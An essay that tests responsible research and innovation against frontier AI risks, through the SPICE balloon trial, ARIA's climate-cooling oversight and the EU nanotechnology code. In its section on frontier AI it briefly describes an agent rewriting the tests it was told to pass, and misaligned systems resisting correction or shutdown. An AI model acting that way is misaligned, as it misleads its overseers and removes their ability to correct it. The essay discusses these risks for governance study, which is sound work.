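# Responsible research and innovation and the risks of frontier AI: what the framework offers, what it misses and how it could be adapted

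## What responsible research and innovation is, and which AI risks it is tested on

Responsible research and innovation (RRI) is an approach to governing new science and technology that took shape in Europe around 2010. Its advocates want the people who fund and carry out research to consider its effects and purposes while it is under way, to involve outsiders in that thinking, and to change the work when they find reason to. Regulation usually comes after the research is over, when a company has to satisfy the state that its new product works, is well made and is safe. That procedure does not require anyone to ask whether the product was worth developing.

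The term reached European policy in May 2011, at a two-day workshop in Brussels. Owen, von Schomberg and Macnaghten (2021) recall in *An unfinished journey?* that few if any delegates had heard of it, and that the European Commission official who opened the meeting asked them to help define it. Scholars have still not agreed on a definition. *Responsible innovation scholarship*, a review of the first ten years of the *Journal of Responsible Innovation*, lists more than sixty related concepts and programmes and describes responsible innovation as contested. Two definitions, however, recur often.

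### Two definitions

René von Schomberg, a philosopher and an official in the Commission's research directorate, circulated one of them in 2011 and set out his reasoning in *A vision of Responsible Research and Innovation* (2013). He defines RRI as a "transparent, interactive process" in which innovators and the rest of society become "mutually responsive" about whether an innovation is ethically acceptable, sustainable and socially desirable.

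Von Schomberg gives each of these words a fixed meaning. An acceptable innovation complies with the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights and its safety standards. A sustainable one contributes to the EU's objective of sustainable development. He bases "desirable" on Article 3 of the Treaty on European Union, which commits the Union to social progress, equality between women and men, a high level of environmental protection, a competitive market economy and several other goals. The argument for using a treaty is that citizens of a modern society disagree about what a good life is, so a public funder should not choose one version and steer research towards it. But citizens have agreed on the treaty democratically, so a funder can aim research at what von Schomberg calls the "right impacts" without imposing anybody's private ideals.

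Stilgoe, Owen and Macnaghten (2013) give a much shorter definition in *Developing a framework for responsible innovation*. For them, responsible innovation means that people look after the future by exercising "collective stewardship" over today's research and new technology. They developed this idea partly alongside a British geoengineering project whose planned balloon trial never went ahead. They don't tie the definition to a treaty or a list of goals. Participants decide as they go what sort of future people want and what taking care of it requires.

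Owen, Macnaghten and Stilgoe (2012) had already pointed out in *Responsible Research and Innovation* that the goals in the treaty approach conflict. They note that a programme devoted to economic growth, cheaper renewable energy and food security, among other things, will have to trade some of these against others, and the list of goals gives no guidance on how to do so. Their own definition, however, doesn't rule out bad goals, so a group of researchers could go through the whole process sincerely and arrive at a terrible goal without violating it.

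The difference between the two definitions matters in practice for catastrophic risk, meaning the risk of sudden or irreversible harm on a very large scale, up to human extinction. Neither definition mentions this risk. Under von Schomberg's, someone worried about a catastrophe could at least appeal to the treaty's commitments on health, the environment and "solidarity between generations". Under the open definition, that person has to raise the subject and persuade the others. However, most of the companies that build the largest AI models are American or Chinese, and an EU treaty has little influence on what they decide to build.

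Von Schomberg's examples of *irresponsible* innovation also suggest what RRI's founders had in mind. Monsanto shipped genetically modified soya to Europe in the 1990s before anyone had settled the wider argument about it, and years of conflict followed. The Dutch government spent 300 million euros over 15 years on an electronic patient record system, which the senate voted down in 2011 over privacy. European authorities rushed in airport body scanners after an attempted attack and had to add safeguards later. These three cases are about failed products and neglected rights. The deadliest example is asbestos, with an estimated European death toll of 400,000, and that harm built up over decades.

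### The dilemma of control

Both definitions assume that people should intervene early. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, gave the standard account of why this is hard in a 1980 book. His account is known as the dilemma of control. Early in the life of a technology, people could control it, but they do not know enough about its harmful consequences to justify doing so. Once the consequences are plain, "control has become costly and slow". The Dutch patient records system fits this account well. It failed over questions such as who owns the data and who answers for mistakes, which would have been fairly easy to settle at the design stage but became very hard to settle once the technology was mature. Von Schomberg quotes a manager at Nokia who estimated that a correction typically costs a thousand times more in the operational phase than in the design phase.

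Collingridge mostly recommended ways of coping with ignorance rather than better forecasting. Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, describe his strategies, of which the best known is to prefer *corrigible* decisions, which people can easily reverse if they turn out to be wrong. Another is to keep several technical options available so that society never depends on one. A system of many small units is easier to change than one with a few very large units that rely on specialised and expensive infrastructure. Genus and Stirling complain that writers on RRI constantly cite the dilemma but engage very little with the rest of Collingridge's work, especially its implications for power and accountability.

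Corrigibility has a limit that matters a great deal for catastrophic risk. The strategy is to make mistakes and then fix them, which assumes that the mistakes leave someone able to do so.

Technology assessment, a forerunner of RRI, began as an effort to tell legislators what a new technology would do. The US Congress gave it its own office in 1972. According to von Schomberg, scholars of science and technology have given up on "technological forecasting" since the 1970s. Later forms of technology assessment follow research as it happens and try to involve more people in it. RRI inherits this outlook, including the view that people can think about the future without trying to predict it.

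The other main ancestor is the ethics programme of the Human Genome Project, the international effort to map and sequence human DNA. James Watson, who directed the project at the US National Institutes of Health, announced in October 1988 that part of its budget would go to studying its effects on society. *Three decades of ethical, legal, and social implications research* (Dolan, Lee and Cho, 2022) traces what followed. The programme's share of the genome centre's budget started at 3 percent and rose to 5 percent in 1991. Congress made 5 percent the legal minimum in 1993. The money paid for research on genetic discrimination by employers and insurers, on privacy, and on when doctors should begin to use new genetic tests.

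The funding gave the programme little authority. In 1996 Francis Collins, Watson's successor, vetoed a plan for an anthology on behavioural genetics. Lori Andrews, who chaired the programme's working group, resigned and accused the genome centre of interfering with the group's budget and positions. Collins denied silencing anyone but conceded that the group had "some limits to its autonomy" because it was not a free-standing commission. Troy Duster, the sociologist who took over from Andrews, asked why the split between sequencing and social consequences should be 95 to 5 and not 50 to 50. After an outside review, the remaining members also resigned.

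RRI was partly a reaction to this model. In their 2021 retrospective, Owen and his co-authors say that Commission staff had come to regard ethics research added to a science programme as inadequate for fields such as AI and brain simulation. Staff wanted reflection to steer the research, whereas earlier programmes had mostly evaluated it from alongside. The Commission's enthusiasm did not last, but RRI should be judged by whether it achieves that steering role.

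### From public questions to four dimensions

Stilgoe and colleagues started from the questions members of the public ask about new technologies, rather than from philosophy. An analysis of 17 public dialogues in the UK, in which citizens discussed a new technology with scientists and policymakers, had found that the same concerns came up whatever the technology was. Stilgoe and colleagues sort these concerns into questions about products, processes and purposes.

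Product questions are about the results of research, including how the risks and benefits will be distributed, what other effects there might be, and what we might never know about. Process questions are about how the work is done, including who controls it, who takes part, and who will take responsibility if things go wrong. Purpose questions, which scientists tend to find most awkward, are about why they are doing the work, who gains, and what the alternatives are. Regulators have well-developed ways of handling product questions, at least those about safety, and ethics committees deal with some process questions, but no institution is obviously responsible for purpose questions. Owen, Macnaghten and Stilgoe argued in 2012 that taking up purpose questions before the work begins is one of the features that set RRI apart.

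To turn the questions into something an organisation can do, Stilgoe and colleagues propose four dimensions, each with a list of techniques.

*Anticipation* means asking systematically what a technology might lead to, without claiming to predict it. One technique is horizon scanning, in which a team regularly searches research papers, patents and news for early signs of developments that could matter later. Another is scenario building, in which participants choose the uncertainties that seem most important, build several different futures out of them, and ask how today's plans would fare in each. A common version crosses two uncertainties to give a grid of four futures. *Responsible Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, 2019), a doctoral dissertation that applies RRI to AI, reports on a June 2017 scenario workshop that brought out dimensions of possible AI futures people had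 been conflating.

*Reflexivity* means that an institution examines its own assumptions, commitments and limits of knowledge in public, so a scientist's private doubts do not count. A laboratory can bring in a social scientist or ethicist to work beside the researchers and question their choices as they make them. A profession or funder can write a code of conduct, which at least forces it to say what it thinks its duties are. The Commission wrote one for nanotechnology in 2008.

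*Inclusion* means involving affected people and the wider public in decisions about research, including how the questions are framed. In a citizens' jury, a small group of ordinary people hears evidence from experts, questions them, deliberates and makes a recommendation. An organisation can also give lay people seats on its expert bodies. About 200 carers and people with dementia help the UK's Alzheimer's Society set research priorities, and some sit on the panels that award grants, which is much more than most public engagement involves. Genus and Stirling report the criticism that public engagement exercises tend to have little influence because the important commitments are made earlier and elsewhere.

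*Responsiveness* is the "capacity to change shape or direction" in answer to new knowledge or outside views, including the capacity to stop. The most concrete technique is the stage gate, a decision point between phases of a project. Managers fix, and preferably publish, the criteria for passing each gate, and a panel can approve, delay or refuse. Value-sensitive design treats a value such as privacy as an engineering requirement. The European body scanners eventually gained features of this sort, showing a stylised figure instead of a picture of the passenger's body and storing nothing. Von Schomberg complains that the authorities could have thought of this much sooner.

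The dimensions are supposed to work together, but responsiveness is special because without it an organisation can run scenarios, publish a code and convene a jury, and then carry on exactly as planned. The genome programme produced a large body of reflection but was similarly free to carry on as planned.

The UK's Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC) uses a variant made up of four verbs: anticipate, reflect, engage and act. "Engage" roughly corresponds to inclusion and "act" to responsiveness. The council recommends that all the researchers it funds show awareness of and commitment to these principles. But it says that it does not wish to be prescriptive, and that detailed consideration may be premature or even unwarranted in some research. UKRI, the council's parent body, still promoted the scheme in July 2026 on its guidance page *Responsible innovation*. The stated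 aims include reducing barriers to the adoption of research as well as avoiding harm. Owen, Macnaghten and Stilgoe had already worried in 2012 that a process for questioning where research is going can easily become a way to help it proceed.

### Frontier AI and its risks

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A small number of companies build them, at great expense, by training on enormous amounts of text and other data. This clearly goes against Collingridge's preference for many small units over a few large ones. The same model can translate a contract, write software or discuss a laboratory procedure, and its developers find out what else it can do partly by watching people use it.

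By late 2026 these models work as agents, planning and carrying out long tasks with software tools and little supervision. They often finish programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have proved mathematical conjectures that people had failed to prove for generations. They write most of the code at the leading companies, including some used to build the next models. Methods for making sure that they pursue the aims their developers want are still imperfect.

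The risks fall under four headings, which overlap.

Misuse is the deliberate use of a model to do harm. It ranges from ordinary fraud to hacking computer networks or getting help to make a dangerous pathogen. RRI has a precedent for this risk in dual-use research, which is done for good ends but has results that could also do serious harm.

An AI system is misaligned when it pursues aims, or uses means, that its developers did not intend. In a minor case, a programmer tells an agent to get a piece of software to pass its tests, and notices that the agent has rewritten the tests. The worry is that a system with far more ability and access could behave in the same way without anyone noticing in time.

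Loss of human control means that people can no longer correct AI systems or shut them down. This could happen if a capable, misaligned system resisted correction, or if people handed work over to AI through a long series of decisions that each seemed sensible, until no one could take it back. AI safety researchers call a system that lets people correct it "corrigible", the word Collingridge used for decisions. Collingridge described late control as expensive and slow, but in this case it might be impossible.

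Diffuse social harm spreads gradually through many uses of a technology. Examples include unfair treatment by automated hiring or lending systems, lost privacy and lost jobs.

RRI is best suited to diffuse harm, as in the cases of the Dutch records and the body scanners. Its techniques for inclusion work well there because the people affected can describe what is happening to them. Misalignment has no real equivalent in the older cases. Asbestos was dangerous, but it had no aims and did not behave differently under inspection. It is an open question whether methods developed for such materials and products carry over to AI.

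People who work on AI governance have long divided along this line. Brundage describes one group concerned with the social and economic effects of existing systems and another concerned with the safety of much more powerful ones, with some writers trying to reconcile the two. He was involved in some of the events he describes, and he thinks RRI is a productive framework for AI. He judged that the field in 2019 did poorly on all four dimensions, with underdeveloped anticipation, too little reflexivity, narrow inclusion and minimal responsiveness. He also argued that writing on RRI had neglected two problems that general-purpose AI makes severe. One is publication, since a developer who releases a general-purpose model cannot foresee everything it can do. The other is cooperation among rival developers.

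### Four questions for each case

The same four questions can be asked of the people responsible for a balloon trial or a language model, although the two technologies have little in common.

A responsible innovation process can be careful and well attended and still never consider the worst outcome. For AI, it matters whether anyone raised catastrophic harm, and misalignment in particular, or whether participants discussed only diffuse social effects.

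The dilemma of control makes it important to ask when the process began. Scrutiny of a model might start before training, between training and release, or after release, and the later it starts, the fewer options remain. Waiting until release also misses any harm the model could do inside the company that built it.

It should be clear which person or body has the authority to stop the work, and it helps to know whether they stood to gain from continuing it. Lori Andrews's working group had a budget and a mandate, but the head of the genome centre could still overrule it. Competition adds a further difficulty, because a company that halts its own project does not stop others from developing the technology. Brundage uses game theory to distinguish two versions of this problem. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, each developer does better by racing ahead whatever the others do, so promises of restraint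 tend to collapse without enforcement. In a Stag Hunt, each developer prefers to be cautious if assured that the others will be too, so a voluntary gate is much more likely to work.

The hardest of the four questions to answer is what changed as a result of the process, such as whether an experiment was cancelled, a release delayed or a system redesigned. An organisation might have made the same decision anyway, because of cost or embarrassment, and credited the process afterwards. The best evidence is a record made at the time that shows what the plan was before the process began and who changed it.

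## The cancelled balloon trial: a research project stopped at a decision gate

The British balloon trial that helped to shape the four dimensions left an unusually full record of this kind. It was part of SPICE (Stratospheric Particle Injection for Climate Engineering), a project that EPSRC and two other UK research councils funded in 2010. A year earlier the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, had called for more research into geoengineering, meaning deliberate, large-scale intervention in the climate to reduce global warming. Big volcanic eruptions temporarily cool the Earth by leaving sulphate particles in the stratosphere, where they reflect sunlight. The SPICE researchers wanted to know whether people could produce a similar effect.

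### The plan and its ethics review

The £1.6 million project had three strands. A group at Bristol looked for suitable particles, a group at Oxford modelled the effects on the climate, and engineers at Cambridge worked on how to get the particles high into the atmosphere. One option was a hose about 20 kilometres long, held up by an enormous balloon. Nobody knew how the hose would behave in the wind, so the engineers planned to fly a one-twentieth-scale version and feed the results into their computer models. A helium balloon would lift a hose one kilometre above an airfield in Norfolk, and a pump would push about 150 litres of water, or two bathfuls, up the hose and out as a mist. In *Experiment Earth*, a book about his three years of research on the project, Stilgoe notes that the water would probably have evaporated before it hit the ground.

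Two university ethics committees looked at the plan. The first said the project involved no animals or human subjects and therefore met the standards for ethical research. The second agreed, and welcomed the team's intention to talk to people who lived near the site.

Neither committee made a mistake by its own rules. Campaigners and scientists who later objected to the test agreed that it was physically harmless, and Stilgoe found that they worried more about it succeeding than failing. A successful flight would have been the UK's first field trial of a geoengineering technology. The critics objected to the purpose of the work, which neither committee was responsible for considering.

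### Five criteria

EPSRC added a further check. The team could not spend money on the balloon until it had passed a stage gate, and EPSRC appointed a panel of five to advise on whether it had: an aerospace engineer, an atmospheric scientist, a member of a civil society organisation and two social scientists. Phil Macnaghten, one of the three authors of the RRI framework, was the chair. According to the University of Durham's *Governing science and technology responsibly*, EPSRC told the panel to look at operational matters and also at "the future applications and impacts" of the research. The panel met in June 2011. Macnaghten (2023), in *Practising responsibility at a UK Funding body*, lists the criteria and the results, which come to this:

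| Criterion | Result in June 2011 |
|---|---|
| The test is safe, and the team has identified and managed the main risks | Passed |
| The test complies with the relevant regulations | Passed |
| The team can explain the nature and purpose of the project clearly to outsiders | More work needed |
| The team has described future applications and their effects, and has a way to review these as new information emerges | More work needed |
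| The team has ways to find out what the public and interested groups think of those applications and effects | More work needed |

A conventional safety review would have covered the first two rows and approved the flight. The panel instead wanted a communications plan, a review of the risks and uncertainties of reflecting sunlight, and more engagement with interested groups.

The fourth criterion brought very large harms into the discussion. Some scientists in the field thought that interfering with a system as poorly understood as the climate would probably be disastrous. A panel had reason to consider this only if it looked beyond the test's two bathfuls of water to the geoengineering that the test stood for. There is also a limit to what small tests can show. The climatologist Alan Robock argues that geoengineering can only really be tested by deploying it at full scale, because the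 climate is too variable for the effect of a smaller effort to stand out. Members of the public made much the same point in discussion groups that Macnaghten held after the cancellation. One woman said that spraying water from one or two kilometres up was fine as research, but that nobody would know the effects of the real thing until someone had done it, and that there was only one chance. The weakness in Collingridge's advice to make mistakes and then correct them is that some mistakes may leave no chance to correct them.

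### From postponement to cancellation

The team had not yet met the panel's three requests when it presented the test at the British Science Festival in September 2011. The University of Cambridge's *SPICE Project announced at British Science Festival* said the test was expected within a few months, and the team was aiming for mid-October. On 26 September EPSRC followed the panel's advice and postponed the test so that the team could do the engagement work first.

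In the same week, more than 50 non-governmental organisations (NGOs) sent a letter of protest to Chris Huhne, the minister responsible for climate policy. The ETC Group, which had earlier campaigned against nanotechnology, led the effort, and Friends of the Earth also signed. As Brumfiel (2011) reported in *SPICE put on ice*, the signatories argued that the test went against the Convention on Biological Diversity's decision on large geoengineering experiments and would weaken Britain's position in climate negotiations.

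The panel's requests had led the researchers to rehearse answers to awkward questions, and during this work a patent application for the delivery system came to light. Its owner, the consultant Peter Davidson, had filed it less than a week before the start of the workshop where SPICE won its funding, and he had served as a mentor at that workshop. Physics World's *Geoengineering balloon trial cancelled* identifies the other two inventors as the Cambridge engineers Hugh Hunt, a leading member of the SPICE team, and Chris Burgoyne. The Conversation reported that the funders had known of the potential conflict of interest before they awarded the grant, but Matthew Watson, the project's leader, had not. EPSRC commissioned a review, which it never published in full, and announced that there was no evidence that anyone had used their position to direct public money for their own benefit. The SPICE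 partners rewrote their agreement so that none of them could claim intellectual property from the project.

In May 2012 the team cancelled the test. Watson gave three reasons in a personal statement in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to decision not to launch the 1km balloon* (2012). First, there were no international rules for geoengineering research, and he felt that even a harmless demonstration was "somewhat premature", though many of his colleagues disagreed. The second reason was the patent. Third, both issues would take time to discuss, and the balloon data would be useful only while the project was running, so another postponement would amount to cancellation. The other 90 percent of SPICE continued, and the engineers studied the effect of wind on a tether by flying kites.

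### What stopped the balloon

ETC was among those who claimed credit for stopping the test, saying that its letter had halted it. Watson (2012), in a blog post titled *Apologies for the hiatus*, replied that anyone who said so was deluded or knowingly claiming influence they had never had. He and Stilgoe both say that the decision to postpone came before the letter arrived, while the Durham account puts the letter first. The dates are too close together to settle much, but the panel had asked for more engagement in June, three months before anyone wrote to the minister. The protest probably did make it harder to revive the test later. It also bore out the panel's concern, since the organisations that signed were the kind the team had not yet talked to.

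The patent explains the cancellation better than the postponement, though it posed no legal obstacle to the trial. Stephen Salter, an engineer at Edinburgh, pointed out in an online discussion, *Geoengineering experiment cancelled amid patent row* (Carana, 2012), that a patent lets its owner stop others from profiting from an idea but not from doing research on it. He added that the team could have learned plenty by pumping water up the hose without releasing any. But the patent did damage trust. It gave critics reason to suspect that someone stood to make money, and the balloon was hard to describe as open-minded research when two members of the team had applied to patent the full-scale method.

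International rules were lacking in 2012, just as they had been when the team applied for funding. But the researchers had since spent a year having to think about this, largely because of the panel.

The strongest evidence that the gate mattered comes from Hunt, who wanted the balloon to fly. He told the Science Media Centre that EPSRC had never given the go-ahead and that the team could not spend the council's money on something it had "expressly told us not to do". Without the gate, the test would very likely have taken place in October 2011, because it had ethical approval, a site and a date, and the researchers had already announced it to the press.

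However, the panel never refused permission. Hunt also complained that EPSRC had taken a very long time and that the team had "had enough of waiting". So the gate delayed the test, and the team's own doubts, the patent and the grant's end date then led to its cancellation. Durham's claim that the framework "led to" the withdrawal is fair but incomplete, and Durham made it in a submission to a national assessment that rewards universities for showing that their research has had effects.

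Jack Stilgoe, Richard Owen and Phil Macnaghten, who wrote the framework, had a similar interest. Macnaghten chaired the panel and Owen had helped to design the gate, so both were describing their own work when they presented SPICE as a case study. The three do concede that the gate came after the councils had funded the project, so the panel could examine the balloon but not whether SPICE should exist. Twelve years later, Macnaghten advised research councils that it is "critically a question of timing".

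Whether stopping was the right result is also debatable. One of the engineers told Stilgoe that after ten years of geoengineering research people still assumed the hardware would work, and that if a balloon and a pipe were not feasible, it would be better to find out now than in twenty years. That seems to me a serious argument, since a failed test might have ruled out a bad option. The campaigners did not believe that anyone would run such a public experiment to see it fail. David Keith, a prominent geoengineering researcher who did not oppose the field, thought the test was misguided for another reason. He said that spraying particles was already cheap, and that the real problems were who would control it and what it would do to the environment.

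### Why a stop was possible

The project was much easier to stop than most research. It depended on public money, most of it from EPSRC, which also controlled the gate. EPSRC only had to withhold a payment, and no private investor was waiting to fund the project instead.

The balloon was also a minor part of a modest grant, and John Shepherd, who had chaired the Royal Society's study, called it "an optional extra". Nobody lost a job or a product when the trial was cancelled, and no competitor was about to fly its own balloon. Hunt did warn that geoengineering would be so affordable that some country would try it without international agreement, and that without earlier research the result could be "crisis management in a few years' time". But he was worried about governments using the technology, and even he accepted that a test would have to wait and take place outside SPICE.

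Finally, the experiment was easy to see. Stilgoe (2015), in *Geoengineering as Collective Experimentation*, observes that computer simulations had done much to make geoengineering look workable, and he asks whether they should be exempt from public oversight just because they happen indoors. The engineers wondered whether they would have had less trouble with a balloon at 999 metres.

A company training a frontier AI model, by contrast, has private investors, billions of dollars at stake and rivals a few months behind, and it runs its experiments inside data centres.

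Even in geoengineering, a funder's decision gate cannot stop researchers who do not need the funder's money. In the autumn of 2022, researchers launched a solar geoengineering test flight in the UK (Temple, 2023). Gernot Wagner, a climate economist at Columbia University, described such efforts as a direct response to other institutions' reluctance to pursue even innocuous-looking research. If he is right, a gate that is too slow can push work towards people who face no gate.

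### Outdoor cooling experiments since 2025

A much larger programme now uses the same idea of a decision gate. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a UK government funder of high-risk research, is spending £56.8 million on possible ways to cool the climate, more than thirty times SPICE's budget. The programme supports 22 teams, some of which want to work outdoors.

ARIA's *Programme oversight + governance* sets out what those teams must do before they receive money for an outdoor experiment. The effects must disappear within 24 hours or be fully reversible, and the team may not release toxic materials. It must identify the communities the work might affect and let them help design the experiment. If local support is insufficient, ARIA puts the experiment on hold. An independent environmental and legal assessment follows. Every team has also signed a pledge to publish its experimental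 data and to let anyone use its patents for research without charge, which addresses one of the problems that led to the balloon trial's cancellation.

The plans then go to an independent committee that includes Stilgoe. ARIA's *Programme oversight and governance* (2025) sets out the committee's four criteria: scientific value, low risk, meaningful engagement with local people, and enough thought about the wider consequences for society. These clearly resemble the SPICE criteria.

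The 24-hour rule, on the other hand, reflects an approach that Stilgoe has criticised. Keith and the lawyer Edward Parson had proposed banning experiments above a certain physical size and freely allowing those below a second, smaller size. Stilgoe objects that such limits leave out an experiment's purpose, and SPICE would have been far below any of them. The same objection could apply to the capability thresholds that AI companies use. ARIA's answer is to use a physical limit only to rule experiments out, never to approve them.

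ARIA has partly fixed the problem of timing. About half of the committee's members were in place early enough to contribute while ARIA was choosing projects. But ARIA had published its plan for the programme before it set up the committee, so the members, like the SPICE panel, arrived after the decision to do this kind of research. Under the 2025 rules, the committee can refuse a team's first application to run an experiment, but ARIA's chief executive, whose agency is paying for the research, decides on a revised application. As a safeguard, ARIA must publish the committee's advice and explain any departure from it, and members are free to criticise the decision in public.

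In December 2025 ARIA used this process to approve experiments on thickening Arctic sea ice near two communities in northern Canada, Cambridge Bay and Qikiqtarjuaq. On 9 December ARIA's Oversight Committee (2025) recommended approval, provided that ARIA confirmed that the team had followed all relevant laws and respected Indigenous rights, and that engagement with local people continued. The chief executive, Ilan Gur, agreed nine days later. His letter of approval, ARIA's *Re-thickening Arctic Sea Ice (RASi) outdoor experiment series* (2025), records that both communities had consented. But Gur approved the money before the legal assessment was finished, and told staff to review the experiments if it found a problem. He also asked staff only for their "very best efforts" to consult the national and international Inuit organisations before work began. This gate was looser than SPICE's, where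 EPSRC withheld the money until the outstanding work was done.

The international rules that Watson found missing in 2012 still do not exist. ARIA's *Who decides?* (November 2026) reported no agreement on who would decide whether to use climate cooling, who would control it, or on what terms.

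## Nanotechnology: the EU code of conduct of 2008 and what came of it

EPSRC could delay the balloon test because it controlled the money for that one small project. Three years before the SPICE panel met, the European Commission had tried something much more ambitious, a code of conduct for everyone in Europe who did or funded nanotechnology research, but it gave nobody the power to enforce the code.

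Nanotechnology is the making and use of materials at a scale of about 1 to 100 nanometres (billionths of a metre). Familiar substances can behave differently at that size, which makes them useful but also makes their effects hard to predict. Manufacturers were already using tiny silver particles to kill bacteria, while toxicologists knew little about what the particles did in the body or the environment.

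### The code

The European Commission adopted the code on 7 February 2008, after a public consultation in 2007. The code was an annex to a recommendation to member states, which is not legally binding under EU law. Governments were supposed to encourage universities, companies and funders to sign up voluntarily, use the principles when setting criteria for grants, and report back every year. The full text is in the Commission's booklet *Commission recommendation on A code of conduct for responsible nanosciences and nanotechnologies* (2009), whose foreword calls the code very likely the most advanced model for governing the field.

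There are seven principles:

- *Meaning*: the public should be able to understand the research, which should respect fundamental rights and serve people's well-being.
- *Sustainability*: research should be safe and ethical, and should not threaten people, animals, plants or the environment, now or in the future.
- *Precaution*: researchers should anticipate possible harm and take proportionate measures against it, while still encouraging progress.
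- *Inclusiveness*: everyone with a stake in the research should be able to take part in decisions about it.
- *Excellence*: research should meet the best scientific standards.
- *Innovation*: governance should encourage creativity and growth.
- *Accountability*: researchers and their organisations should remain accountable for the social, environmental and health effects that their work may have on "present and future generations".

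Under the more specific guidelines that follow, funders should ask for a risk assessment with every proposal, and researchers should think about future uses "at the earliest stages", with outsiders taking part. The Commission also advised against three kinds of research. Researchers should not work on enhancing healthy people in ways that lead to addiction, or solely to boost physical performance illicitly. Until studies of long-term safety exist, they should avoid deliberately putting nano-objects into the human body, or into food, toys and cosmetics. Funders should not support research that could violate fundamental rights or ethical principles, and the Commission gave the example of "artificial viruses with pathogenic potentials".

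That example is the closest the code comes to catastrophic risk. It appears in brackets, and the code neither defines which viruses count nor gives a procedure for deciding. Under another guideline, ethics committees should examine how they review dual-use research, but the issues highlighted there are informed consent and limits on publishing health research. The code does not mention the fear of self-replicating nanomachines, which had featured in public debate a few years earlier. It deals mainly with toxic particles, public trust and rights, much like the cases von Schomberg used to explain RRI.

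National ministers gave the recommendation a lukewarm response. In September 2008 they invited member states to "take note" of it and asked the Commission to consider Europe's competitiveness when revising it.

### Who knew about it and who followed it

The best evidence on what happened next comes from NanoCode, an EU-funded project to help people apply the code. It collected 304 questionnaires between August and October 2010 and then consulted about 150 people in interviews and focus groups. More than 400 different people took part. *Stakeholder's Attitudes towards the European Code of Conduct for Nanosciences & Nanotechnologies* (Grobe, Kreinberger and Funda, 2011) reports the results. The project had looked for people who helped plan, manage, fund or regulate nanotechnology research, so the sample should have been unusually well informed.

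| Response | Share | People who answered |
|---|---|---|
| Had heard of the code before the survey | 52% | 298 |
| Thought the code an appropriate way to put its principles into practice | 75% | 237 |
| Knew of any government measures to promote it | 20% | 246 |
| Worked for an organisation that had adopted it | 21% | 118 |
| Worked for an organisation that mentioned it in its policy guidelines or mission statement | 8% | 175 |

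The awareness figure averages two very different groups. In France, the project invited about 1,000 people, and many of those who replied were ordinary laboratory scientists. Only about 30 percent of the French respondents knew of the code, compared with 58 of 69 respondents in the other countries with large nanotechnology programmes. The French figure is probably the better guide, because the Commission wanted to change the behaviour of laboratory scientists. Some of those who said they knew of the code added that they had never read it.

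The adoption figure is also too high. Only 118 people answered the question, and 25 of them, or about 21 percent, said yes. If everyone who skipped it worked somewhere that had not adopted the code, the share falls to about 8 percent. Some respondents were outside the EU and could not formally adopt the code, so the true figure for Europe lies between the two. Respondents also overestimated adoption by governments. Of the 92 who answered a question about this, 41 percent believed that their government had adopted the code, but only the Netherlands had.

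More than 80 percent of respondents agreed with six of the seven principles. Accountability drew the most opposition, with 52 of 296 rejecting it. Researchers thought it unfair to make them answer for what later generations might do with basic science, and one asked whether Einstein should be held responsible for Hiroshima. The French and German wording added to the opposition because it suggested legal liability. German respondents all wanted the principle changed before any further discussion of adopting the code.

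These researchers had a point, because someone who studies how particles form has little control over what a company makes from them twenty years later. But the principle also covered organisations, which can track the consequences of their research and change what they do. The objection is much weaker still when the same organisation does the research and sells the product, as frontier AI companies do.

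About 69 percent found the code too general and wanted guidance for particular uses, while others wanted to extend it to all of science. One respondent warned that strictly applying the guideline on food, cosmetics and the body would amount to a moratorium on some nanomedicine. Another thought governments avoided promoting the code because doing so would suggest that nanotechnology was dangerous.

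Fifty-eight percent of respondents thought that voluntary codes needed "teeth", and the share was higher among business respondents (22 of 33). Suggestions ranged from audits and public criticism to cutting off grants. The project team's conclusions, in the *Final Report Summary* on CORDIS, the Commission's database of research results, were more cautious. The team recommended fundamentally revising the code to make it a voluntary standard with checkable criteria. They called priority in public funding for those who complied a "possible, though controversial" incentive, and thought it pointless to promote the existing text any harder until the Commission had revised it.

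### Why compliance was limited

In *Responsibilisation phenomena*, the legal scholar Ruggiu (2014) compared the NanoCode results with two consultations that the Commission ran itself. The second, in 2009 and 2010, received only 49 responses, 19 of them from people who said they were applying the code. Ruggiu gave three reasons for the limited compliance.

Public authorities did little to support the code. There was no official platform to explain it or help people follow it, and only the Dutch government backed it with measures such as incentives and rewards.

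Ruggiu also argues that the code seemed to distribute responsibility unfairly. The Commission had limited it to research to keep it realistic, but this left researchers with duties that they thought belonged equally to manufacturers and retailers. In the Commission's second consultation, three quarters of respondents, and 89 percent of the researchers, said that the code should not stop at research. The Commission's original draft had three principles, precaution, inclusiveness and integrity, and respondents to the 2007 consultation suggested adding accountability. Ruggiu quotes a 2010 text in which von Schomberg calls it unreasonable to hold any individual responsible for the side effects of collective action.

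His most developed explanation is poor communication. Readers had to get through a preamble in official language before they reached the code, and its principles did not match its guidelines. Terms such as "ethical" and "moral threats" had no clear meaning. The EU's stated aims also shifted between documents. Fundamental rights were prominent in the 2007 consultation paper, but by the time ministers responded, the emphasis was on competitiveness and technical progress.

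All of this is plausible, but I doubt that clearer drafting would have made much difference. Most respondents liked the principles as written and still didn't adopt the code. The countries with the most nanotechnology, whose experts knew the code best, were also the most critical of it. A simpler explanation is that ignoring the code had no consequences. A nanotechnology laboratory that had never read it could apply for its next grant as usual, without passing a stage gate like the one in SPICE. The Commission had recommended that governments build the principles into their funding criteria, which would have created thousands of small decision gates, but almost none did. Ruggiu himself suggests stage gates and making compliance a condition of funding. The EU's later code for general-purpose AI is also voluntary, but it is backed by a binding law.

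### Social scientists in the laboratory

The United States relied less on written principles and more on researchers. According to the National Nanotechnology Coordination Office's *Responsible Development, Social Science, and the National Nanotechnology Initiative (NNI)* (2024), the National Science Foundation spent more than $23 million between 2005 and 2015 on two centres for the study of nanotechnology in society, one at the University of California, Santa Barbara, and one at Arizona State University.

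The Arizona centre called its approach anticipatory governance. CNS-ASU's *Annual Report for Award #0937591* (2012) describes a combination of foresight, public engagement, and social scientists working alongside natural scientists. These correspond fairly closely to anticipation, inclusion and reflexivity in the RRI framework. ASU News' *ASU awarded $6.5M to study nanotechnology, society*, which announced the renewal of the centre's grant after five years, described the aim as managing new technologies "while such management is still possible". The centre responded to this problem, which is Collingridge's dilemma of control, by starting in the laboratory, before there was a product.

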